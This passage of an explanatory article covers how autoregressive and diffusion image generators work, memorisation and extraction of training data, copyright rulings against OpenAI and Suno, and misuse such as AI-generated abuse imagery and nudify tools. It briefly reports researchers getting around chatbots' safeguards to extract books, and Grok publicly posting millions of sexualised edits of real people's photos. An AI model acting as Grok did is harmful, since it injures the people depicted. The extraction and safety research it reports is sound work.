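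The first DALL-E treated a caption and its picture as a single sequence of tokens. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) describes an encoder that compressed a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, a sequence 192 times shorter than the list of all brightness values. In training, a transformer learned to predict sequences of up to 256 text tokens from the caption followed by the 1,024 image tokens. To draw a fox, the program supplied the text tokens and the model added image tokens one at a time, just as a language model writes a story. Because the words were the beginning of the sequence, the model needed no separate text encoder, cross-attention between two networks or prediction of noise.

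The chipmaker Nvidia published a far larger model of this type in November 2026. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes how Nvidia built it from an existing language model. The model's codebook has 196,560 entries, compared with 8,192 for DALL-E. Each token stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens. Nvidia trained the model on about 326 million captioned pictures from web collections and 48 million made by another generator.

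Nvidia then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The method carries over from language models with little change because the image model also outputs a series of tokens. The model drew 32 pictures for each prompt, and another model scored them, basing 70 percent of the score on how well the picture matched the prompt and 30 percent on technical quality. Training then made the tokens of the higher-scoring pictures for each prompt more likely. Nvidia reports that the model became better at lettering and at getting the number and position of objects right.

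Generating a picture's tokens in order is a weakness of this method. A picture has no natural starting point, but the model must start somewhere, and unlike in text, it can't make up for an early mistake later. Generating thousands of tokens one after another is also slow. Another Nvidia model starts with masked tokens and fills in many at once, which applies the idea of diffusion to tokens. Nvidia's *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image* reports that this model generates 1,024-by-1,024-pixel pictures 42.4 times as fast as Emu3.5, an autoregressive model whose codebook it uses.

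### From DALL-E 2 to Images 2

OpenAI moved from tokens to diffusion and back within about four years. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh et al., 2022) describes DALL-E 2, which used CLIP, a pair of encoders for text and pictures. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, and a picture and an unrelated caption dissimilar ones. DALL-E 2 first produced a CLIP vector for a picture that would suit the prompt. A diffusion model then generated a small picture from this vector, and two more diffusion models enlarged it.

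A CLIP vector records a picture's content and style well, but it loses much of the information about how objects are arranged. When Ramesh and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it often mixed up the colours. It also garbled the lettering on signs.

DALL-E 3 also used diffusion, but its main innovation was in the training captions. Betker and colleagues argued in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023) that image models ignore parts of a prompt because web captions are so poor. A caption may mention a fox but leave out the newspaper, the armchair and the colour of the wallpaper. The researchers trained a model to write detailed captions and used these for 95 percent of the training examples. Users tend to write much shorter prompts, so a language model expanded each prompt before the image model received it. For example, "a fox reading a newspaper"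 might become a paragraph describing the light, the furniture and the fox's fur.

Lettering in generated images got better but remained unreliable. Betker and colleagues suspected the cause was the text encoder, which received whole words as tokens rather than individual letters. The same lack of letter-level input made DeepSeek-V3 miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an autoregressive generator inside GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of that model. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design of the Images 2 series that followed in 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI used the phrase "GPT for images" when it released Images 2.0. The phrase may mean that the model generates images as tokens, but it would also fit a system in which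 a language model plans the picture and a diffusion model draws it.

Nvidia's model therefore gives outsiders their best view of how a large autoregressive image generator works today. Nvidia released its weights on 25 November for non-commercial research, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The recommended set-up uses four data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far more than a home computer has. Nvidia's complete system, which uses other models to help with planning and selection, scored 86.0 on one test of pictures for business use, against 83.2 for GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0. OpenAI's model scored higher on two other tests. So an autoregressive design can compete with a leading product of spring 2026, but these scores don't show which design OpenAI chose.

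### What changes when one model handles text and pictures

OpenAI says that integrating the image generator into GPT-4o let it include legible text, follow detailed instructions and draw on everything the chat model had learned, which were improvements over DALL-E 3. This is plausible, because a model that writes has learned how words are spelled and what a newspaper's front page contains. When text and picture share one sequence, the model can use that knowledge to generate every image token.

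Integration isn't the only way to produce legible text, though. FLUX 3 uses flow matching, and Black Forest Labs reports that it renders text accurately in several languages. Better captions, larger text encoders and more training also improve lettering, so legible text doesn't prove that an autoregressive model made a picture. It is also no longer a reliable sign that a photograph is real. The Next Web reports about 99 percent text accuracy in any script for Images 2.0, though that figure is its developer's own claim.

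World knowledge can likewise come from outside the image model. In Nvidia's system, language models plan the picture and look up information when necessary. The generator then produces up to four candidates, and another model picks the best. On WISE, a test whose prompts require general knowledge, these additions raised the score from 46.3 to 88.6 without changing the image model. On GenEval2, which checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for, the score rose from 31.7 to 52.6. Much of the apparent knowledge in a picture may therefore come from text that other programs wrote before the drawing began. Images 2.0 similarly uses web search to make up for training data that end in December 2025.

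A diffusion model always produces a picture, whatever the prompt asks for. It cannot reply in words, so a product built on one needs another program to decline requests. A model that produces both text and image tokens can write a refusal instead of starting a picture.

### Starting from a supplied photograph

All these generators can also work from an existing picture. The simplest technique with diffusion is to start the loop partway. The program adds noise to a user's photograph, then removes it guided by a new prompt. If it stops adding noise at a signal share of 0.25, the bright pixel keeps half its value beneath the noise. Across the picture, this is enough to preserve the rough layout, while the model supplies the details. Adding more noise gives the prompt more influence and preserves less of the photograph.

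Inpainting changes only part of a picture. The user marks an area, and the program gives the network the rest of the photograph and a map of the gap. The network then fills the gap so that light, perspective and texture match the surroundings. In 2021, Rombach and colleagues tested an early model by showing people a real photograph next to a version with a filled-in area and asking which they preferred. People chose the altered version 21 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent that would indicate no preference for the real photograph.

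The technique is now routine. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, published by Black Forest Labs on 3 December 2026, shows how a user can brush over part of a picture and describe the change. One example replaces the jacket and hat of a person in front of misty mountains and leaves the mountains unchanged. The company promises that everything outside the marked area stays intact. In the fast mode, editing a one-megapixel picture takes about four seconds and costs 1.5 cents.

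Newer models can also edit a picture without a marked area. Developers train them on supplied pictures paired with instructions, so a sentence such as "make the fox wear glasses" is enough. *More Consistent Characters and Styles* describes an earlier FLUX family that could keep a character the same while changing the background and action. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference pictures at once, and anyone can download it.

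An autoregressive model edits a picture by continuing a sequence. Nvidia's encoder turns the supplied photograph into tokens, which are placed in the sequence with the instruction, and the model then generates the tokens of a new picture. Each result becomes part of the input for the next, so the user can keep asking for changes. But the model redraws the entire picture, including the parts that should stay the same, and the codebook limits how exactly it can reproduce them. When Nvidia encoded and decoded about 178,000 pictures without editing them, the average accuracy score corresponded to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. With the earlier encoder from Emu3.5, the error was about 13. Such errors are small for a landscape but can matter in a face or small print. A program can avoid them outside a marked area by copying the original pixels back.

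Reference pictures also change what a model needs to have learned. A generator can draw a well-known politician from a name alone only if its training data included enough captioned pictures of that person. With a photograph in the prompt, it needs only general information about faces, bodies and light, because the photograph shows what the person looks like. Removing a person's pictures from the training data therefore doesn't stop a generator from depicting that person if a user can upload a photograph of them.

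## Is the output new, or copied from the training data?

Most of what generative models produce matches nothing in their training data. But they also memorise some examples, storing them in their weights, and can reproduce them nearly unchanged. New images from diffusion models are harder to explain than copies, because a model that met its training objective perfectly could produce only copies.

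### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

The one-pixel example already shows copying from the training data. With the best possible estimate at every step, each run ended at either the bright training picture or the dark one.

Full-size pictures would fare no better. The best estimate of the original is again an average, a mixture of all the training pictures. The proportion of picture *i* in this mixture, *q*ᵢ, is the probability that the noisy picture started out as picture *i*:

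*q*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2(1 − *a*)) / [exp(−*d*₁² / 2(1 − *a*)) + exp(−*d*₂² / 2(1 − *a*)) + …]

Here *a* is the share of signal left, and *d*ᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and training picture *i* after the program multiplies the training picture's values by √*a*. The formula is another softmax, with closeness as the score. For a pixel at 0.5, the bright picture makes up 52 percent of the mixture when 1 percent of the signal is left, 76 percent when half is left, and more than 99.9 percent when 90 percent is left.

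Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the process as a positive feedback loop. The closer the noisy picture comes to one training picture, the larger that picture's share of the mixture becomes, which pulls the result closer still. By the last step, the mixture contains only one training picture. A perfectly trained network would therefore just reproduce randomly chosen training pictures. Anything new must come from the network's failure to reach its objective, but this doesn't explain why the network produces recognizable pictures, such as foxes, instead of static.

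### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli's answer concerns convolutional networks, a common design for image models. Such a network computes each pixel's next value from a small neighbourhood around it and applies the same weights everywhere in the picture. At best it can compare the patch around each pixel with patches from the training data, whereas the formula requires comparing the whole noisy picture with whole training pictures. Two distant parts of the picture may therefore end up matching different training pictures.

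Suppose two training pictures have four patches each. If each patch of the result can come from either picture, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible results, of which two are the originals and 14 are new. Because the network applies the same weights everywhere, a patch can also appear in a different place. With eight possible patches in each of four places, the number of possible results rises to 8⁴ = 4,096.

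Real patches overlap, so neighbouring ones have to agree. Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with one black and one white training picture and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. This produces black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Many patterns break this rule, but the number that satisfy it still grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

The theory gives a formula that turns noise into pictures without any training. To test it, the researchers gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results picture by picture, using four sets of small pictures of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces. They measured the match with *r*², the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for. The paper's summary gives medians of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each set,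 while the detailed results list medians from 0.89 to 0.96. This is very accurate for a theory of a neural network's output, although the researchers did fit one quantity, the patch size, which they matched to the neighbourhood size they measured in the trained networks at each stage.

The patch size also explains why image models make familiar mistakes such as drawing trousers with the wrong number of legs. Late in the process, the neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a garment can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. The trained networks drew trousers with three legs, and the formula predicted them from the same noise.

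Many image models also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, trained on the everyday objects, the unchanged patch theory reached a median of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. In the largest group of pictures, the theory predicted a mosaic, and the network seemed to have formed a coherent object from it. Large commercial generators use attention heavily and often work on compressed pictures, so the patch theory can explain at most part of how they produce images.

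Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, object that small neighbourhoods aren't enough even in simpler networks. They trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 faces and had each one generate pictures from the same noise. Pooling layers shrink the picture inside the network so that each output pixel depends on a larger area. The standard version, which has three of these layers, drew new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four mostly copied training pictures, and one with two produced badly distorted faces.

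Those results fit the patch theory fairly well, since a larger neighbourhood should bring more copying. But when Levine and Weiss reduced the number of values the network computes at each position, leaving the neighbourhood unchanged, the faces came out blurred. They also restricted a much simpler mathematical model to small patches, and it didn't produce good new faces either. They conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its network's limitations happen to suit the kind of picture it generates. The mosaic theory can explain where new combinations come from, but not why one network's combinations look realistic and another's don't.

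### Why pictures come out new before they come out copied

The length of training also affects how much a model copies. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They repeatedly generated 10,000 pictures during training and counted the copies. A picture counted as a copy if its distance from the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

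The faces became good after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training pictures. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training picture, or roughly 150,000 steps for 512 pictures and 1.2 million for 4,096. Between these two points, the network produces good faces that aren't copies. With fewer than about 330 pictures, copying starts before the faces are good. With all 32,768 pictures, the network still predicted noise almost as well on unfamiliar faces as on its training faces after 11 million steps.

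Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which networks learn. Networks first learn smooth, broad patterns, which are nearly the same for any large collection of faces. Much later, they learn the sharp details that pull the result towards one particular picture. Larger training sets still delayed copying when the researchers had every network process each picture equally often, so the delay doesn't arise simply because pictures in a small set are repeated more. Larger networks reached both points sooner. If a collection is too large for the network to store, copying never begins, however long training lasts.

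Unlike the data in this experiment, picture collections from the web contain duplicates. In the formula for the ideal estimate, a picture that occurs a hundred times has a hundred times the weight of one that occurs once. A model may therefore copy a picture that is repeated many times in its training data, even if it doesn't copy the average one.

By 2023, several research groups had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its training pictures. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that such models stored individual pictures even when trained on billions of captioned images. Earlier work also found that text prompts make copying worse. A likely reason is that an unusual caption can single out one training picture, so the model has only one example of what to generate from it.

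Some researchers suspected at the time that diffusion models made better pictures because they memorised more. Attempts to reduce memorisation seemed to support this suspicion. Developers could steer generation away from the training pictures or deliberately corrupt the pictures and captions used in training, but this often made the output worse.

Shah and colleagues argue that a model needs to memorise only for the last steps, where it adds fine detail. For the early steps, which decide the layout, their method makes a single noisy version of each training picture and trains the network only on that. Even a network that memorised the noisy versions perfectly couldn't recover the originals from them. For the last steps, the method trains on clean pictures as usual. They report much less copying with no loss of quality, in tests that included sets of only 300 faces. Copying therefore seems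 to result from how developers train a model, and they can reduce it.

### New sentences, familiar ideas

The same puzzle arises with language models. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly on a finite collection of text would give each possible next word a probability equal to how often, as a share of cases, it followed the preceding words in that collection. After a long enough opening, only one continuation would be left, and the model would copy it from the training data. Real models generalise across similar passages, which leaves many plausible ways to continue.

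Researchers can measure how new a model's output is by counting how many of its short word sequences never occur in the training text. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that this method requires the complete training data, which companies rarely release, and that it counts a close paraphrase as new.

A new sentence can also express an idea that every other model would have offered. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on what real chatbot users had typed and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They tested more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail. They used another program to turn each answer into a vector, then measured how similar the vectors' directions were, with 1 meaning the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity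 above 0.8.

Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Random sampling varies the wording but often not the idea, and more randomness increased variety only a little. With a temperature of 2 and a sampling method designed for variety, 61 percent of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

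*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures overstate the sameness. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different requests, which naturally have little in common. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. For such pairs, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't account for all the similarity.

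The best-known example in the dispute is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. The figure was 90.2 percent in answers from 43 models that the original team supplied. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Neither team asked people for metaphors under the same conditions, so it is still unclear whether language models are less varied than a crowd of human writers.

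### How researchers find stored text

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a particular piece of its training data. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens from a text the model was trained on, enter the first 50 as the prompt and check whether the model continues with the other 50. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead compute the probability of that continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens.

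They count a passage as extractable if the model's probability of producing it is at least 0.1 percent, or about once in 1,000 attempts. This test is stricter than it sounds, because a 50-token passage reaches 0.1 percent only if its tokens have an average probability of about 87 percent. If each token had a probability of 30 percent, which is plenty for a sensible next word, the probability of the whole passage would be less than one in 10²⁶.

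To check whether a model could reach the threshold by chance on a text it had never processed, Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models on a 2025 novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. Passages above the threshold must therefore be stored in the weights in some form, although nobody can say where.

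Exact matching misses copies with a changed comma or word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Llama model produces the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a probability of 14 percent, but produces either the exact text or one of two close variants with a probability of at least 36 percent. For OLMo 2 32B, another open-weight model, counting near matches raises the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

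These rates apply to prompts taken from the training text. Someone who asks for a story about a fox doesn't supply the first half of a stored passage, so ordinary output probably repeats training text less often, though we can't tell from these tests how much less.

### Which books models store

The 2025 study covered 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training. The researchers chose half the books at random and the other half deliberately, including bestsellers and works by authors who had sued Meta. They tested a new passage every ten characters through each book.

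Most of the models had stored little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, but its results varied greatly between books. The table shows the share of each book found in passages that a model reproduces with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% |
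|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated the entire 304-page *Harry Potter* book almost word for word when given only its first few words. It had also stored all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average over random passages from Books3 would hide both cases, because only about 0.6 percent of those passages could be extracted from the model. These results support both companies that call memorisation a rare fault and authors who call the models copying machines.

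Repetition explains part of the difference. Each time a passage appears in training, the program slightly raises the probability of its tokens. This happens only a few times for a page from an obscure novel, but it happens for every website that repeats a famous quotation. Microsoft's Phi 4 is good evidence of this effect because its developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only four short stretches, all of them widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and lines from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study had all stored the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites quote.

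But repetition on the web can't be the only cause, since models of similar size differ widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had stored about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek's 67B model. Larger models generally stored more than smaller ones, and each generation of Llama typically stored more than the last. Developers can influence how much a model stores, for example by removing duplicates before training. Nobody fully understands why a model stores one passage and not another.

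Commercial products add safeguards meant to stop such output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these products in August and September 2025. The researchers supplied the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation and then kept asking for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent. These figures count only long passages nearly identical to the book. The other two products reproduced text only after the researchers got around their safeguards, and the amount ranged from part of one chapter to nearly whole books.

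Harry Potter was again an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, choosing mainly titles that Llama 3.1 70B had stored, and most attempts recovered 10 percent or less. They also used different settings for each product, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models have since been succeeded by newer ones. The results still show that memorisation is not limited to open-weight models, and that safeguards don't reliably keep stored books from coming out.

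### New, distinctive and original

All these tests define newness statistically. A result is new if it matches nothing in the training data, or if it is far enough from the nearest example by some chosen measure. Even television static would count as new. The tests don't determine whether a new result is original, which lawyers and art critics judge by different standards.

Copyright law limits how much a work can take from an earlier one. In the United States, the test is whether the two are substantially similar, so a rewritten chapter of a novel could infringe even if none of its sentences appeared in the training data. Whether the new work deserves its own protection is a separate question. Mukherjee and Chang cite a legal scholar, Vermont, who would reserve copyright for works that are "novel and unrepeatable", meaning that nobody else is likely to create them independently. By that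 standard, a common comparison, such as time to a river, would not deserve protection even if its wording were new.

Mukherjee and Chang also propose a statistical test that courts could use as evidence. It compares a group of works by a model with a group by people and checks whether both could come from the same distribution. For pictures, five to ten from each group are often enough. The test reliably distinguished AI-generated art from human art, while people in an earlier study could tell them apart only about 58 percent of the time. Mukherjee and Chang take the test's result as evidence that models mostly don't copy their training data.

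That conclusion goes further than the test allows. A model that drew the same ten training pictures over and over would also differ statistically from human artists as a group, so distinctive output isn't necessarily new. One copied picture among thousands of new ones would hardly affect the result, even though that picture might be the one that leads to a lawsuit. Mukherjee and Chang say that their method answers the empirical question but leaves the legal one open.

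Originality in art depends more on the idea or style than on how much one file differs from another. In 2022, the judges at the Colorado State Fair gave the digital art prize to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture Jason Allen had made with Midjourney. One judge later admitted not realising that AI had generated it. The prize shows that the picture impressed the judges, but not how similar it was to Midjourney's training data. Measuring that similarity couldn't have settled whether the picture deserved to win.

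### Memorised works in court

Memorisation raises the copyright questions of whether an answer that repeats a protected text is an unlawful copy, and whether the model that contains the text is one too. The first two American judgments on training language models largely avoided both questions. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, the judges held that training can be fair use, an exception to copyright, within limits. They also noted that the authors who sued hadn't brought convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books.

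The extraction results could supply such evidence in some cases, but they make it harder for authors to sue as a group. A class action in the United States generally requires that all members have suffered a common injury. The study of 200 books found that what a model has stored differs from book to book, even between works by the same author, so extracting *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B does not show whether the model has also stored *Sandman Slim*.

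A German court has gone further on the second question. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reported.

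Conventus Law's *Germany Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI* explains why the court concluded that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training, and ChatGPT had produced them in response to very simple questions, such as what the refrain of a certain song was. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model.

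On this point the court reasoned as researchers do in the extraction tests. Researchers can't point to the weights that hold *Harry Potter* either, but they infer from the output that the book is there. The court's next step, treating text stored in this way as a reproduction under the law, is more open to dispute. The court also held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining clearly didn't apply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law for the Council of Europe. The court saw no need to consult the European Court of Justice, although a Hungarian case on related questions was already pending there. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, describes some of the reasoning as helpful and some as unconvincing.

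The same court ruled similarly on music on 31 July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against Suno, an American company whose program generates songs. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Fairly simple prompts had repeatedly produced music identical or very similar to these songs. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the judges therefore regarded Suno, not the user who typed the prompt, as the main creator of the infringing output.

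They also compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work in compressed form and loses some detail. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in a journalists' union newsletter, notes that this contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The comparison suits a thoroughly memorised song but suits the rest of the training data much less well, because a JPEG file reproduces its picture every time, while a model may reproduce almost all of one book and almost none of another.

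Neither judgment settles the matter for Europe. OpenAI appealed the first, and Preiss and Hersey (2025), writing for the news service MLex, expected the appeal to focus on whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction. The case went to the Higher Regional Court in Munich (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*) and was still under appeal in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

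If only the output counts as a copy, a company can comply by keeping stored lyrics out of its answers. If the model itself is a copy, that isn't enough, and everyone who distributes the weights may also be distributing the songs. Cooper and colleagues cautiously guess that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. Under the stricter view, each download could count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, and American courts could order such copies destroyed, as they have with pirated DVDs.

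## Which kinds of misuse does this way of generating make easier?

Generative models reduce the effort and skill needed to forge photographs, write fraudulent letters and circulate instructions for weapons, all of which people did long before the models existed. Which misuses become easier, and by how much, depends on the properties of generation described in the earlier sections.

The timing of the harm also matters. A faked nude picture of a real person does harm as soon as someone else sees it, and in Britain it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child even if nobody else ever sees it. A persuasive letter or an explanation of a chemical reaction does no harm until somebody uses it, and most people who ask for one have an ordinary reason. An analyst can often recognise an abusive picture by looking at it, but can't tell from a letter asking for money whether it will go to a charity's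 donors or to the targets of a fraud.

### New pictures and lists of old ones

Companies use hash matching to look for known illegal pictures. A program reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of pictures that analysts have already judged illegal. The list contains only hashes, so a company can use it without holding the pictures.

In a simple version, the program shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares. It writes a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for every darker one, giving a 64-digit code. Saving the picture at lower quality might flip two or three digits, so a program that accepts up to five differences still finds the copy. If every digit were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 digits, and they would differ in five or fewer less than once in a trillion comparisons. Real pictures are less random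 than that. Commercial systems use more elaborate codes but rely on the same gap between a copy and a different picture. Another kind of hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only identical files.

A newly generated picture isn't a copy of a known one, so its hash matches nothing on the list. Once analysts find it, they can add its hash to the list and block further copies. But the person who made it can run the generator again from different starting noise and get a picture with a different hash.

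Hash matching still works on what users upload. When OpenAI added an image generator to GPT-4o in March 2025, it compared every uploaded picture with known abuse material, using a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches, reported them to NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children, and banned the accounts involved. For new material, including the generator's own output, it had to use a classifier, a program that estimates from the content whether a picture is illegal and is more likely to be wrong than a match with a known file.

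The best counts of such material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view and assess it. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos they saw that year. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the AI images in which analysts recorded the child's sex.

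The charity's figure of a 26,385 percent increase in videos needs careful reading because it starts from only 13 files. The total grew by 14 percent, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both years' totals count the same kinds of material, the number of still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600 while the number of videos rose sharply. Reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). AI material remains a fairly small share of all the abuse imagery the charity handles.

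All these numbers count only the material analysts found, and more exists. Much of it is stored on private computers or is sent through encrypted networks. Analysts also have trouble telling it apart from photographs. The charity reports that analysts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it and know that the scene never took place.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

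Suppose a training collection covers 1,000 subjects and 1,000 settings. A thousand pictures could show each subject and each setting once, but they would cover only 1,000 of the million possible pairs. A generator that has learned the subjects and settings separately can attempt the other 999,000. This is how it can draw a fox reading a newspaper even if its training data contains no such picture.

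Because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, one trained only on harmless pictures can still produce harmful ones. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that a model that has learned the concepts of a child and of sexual activity can combine them unless effective safeguards prevent it. Deleting every illegal picture from the training data is therefore not enough. The developer would also have to remove most examples of one of the two concepts, and sexual content is the more practical one to remove. OpenAI reports using classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data for Images 2.5.

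For many other combinations, no such choice exists. Politicians and prison cells are both ordinary subjects of news photographs, and a generator without them would be of little use for history lessons or satire. The GPT-4o generator could draw many public figures from a written request alone. OpenAI had tried to block all pictures of public figures in its DALL-E models. In 2025 it dropped this block for adult public figures, citing educational, historical, satirical and political uses, and let them opt out. It continued to forbid particular kinds of picture, such as erotic ones.

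The abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation finds don't prove its explanation that models can make them by combining concepts learned separately. Offenders also customise open-weight models with real abuse photographs, from which the models learn the forbidden combination directly, and an analyst usually can't tell from a finished picture which method produced it. Models can also struggle to combine concepts correctly, as DALL-E 2 did with coloured cubes. Newer models follow detailed requests much better, including harmful ones.

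### A photograph in the prompt

Users can give a model a photograph of the person they want to depict, so private people can become targets as well as celebrities. Nudify apps, for example, can make a fake nude from just a school portrait or a holiday photo.

Teenagers have been among the first to use these tools. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and 11 boys had helped to make or circulate the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, people circulated thousands of sexual fakes on Telegram. The victims came from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military, and more than 80 percent of those arrested were teenagers.

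CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives the newest British figures, which come from Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. The service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures that the children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These counts may include pictures made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

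### Grok in January 2026

The largest known episode involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, rather than a specialised app. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. In December 2025 Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users, according to a lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Anyone could then ask the account to change a photograph that somebody else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" as a typical request.

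Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. These counts come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation.

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The reporters used one AI model to detect women in 525,000 of the images and another to classify images as sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their cautious estimate was 41 percent, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, classed about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January as sexualised. Scaled up to the full set,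 that is just over three million images of women, men and children.

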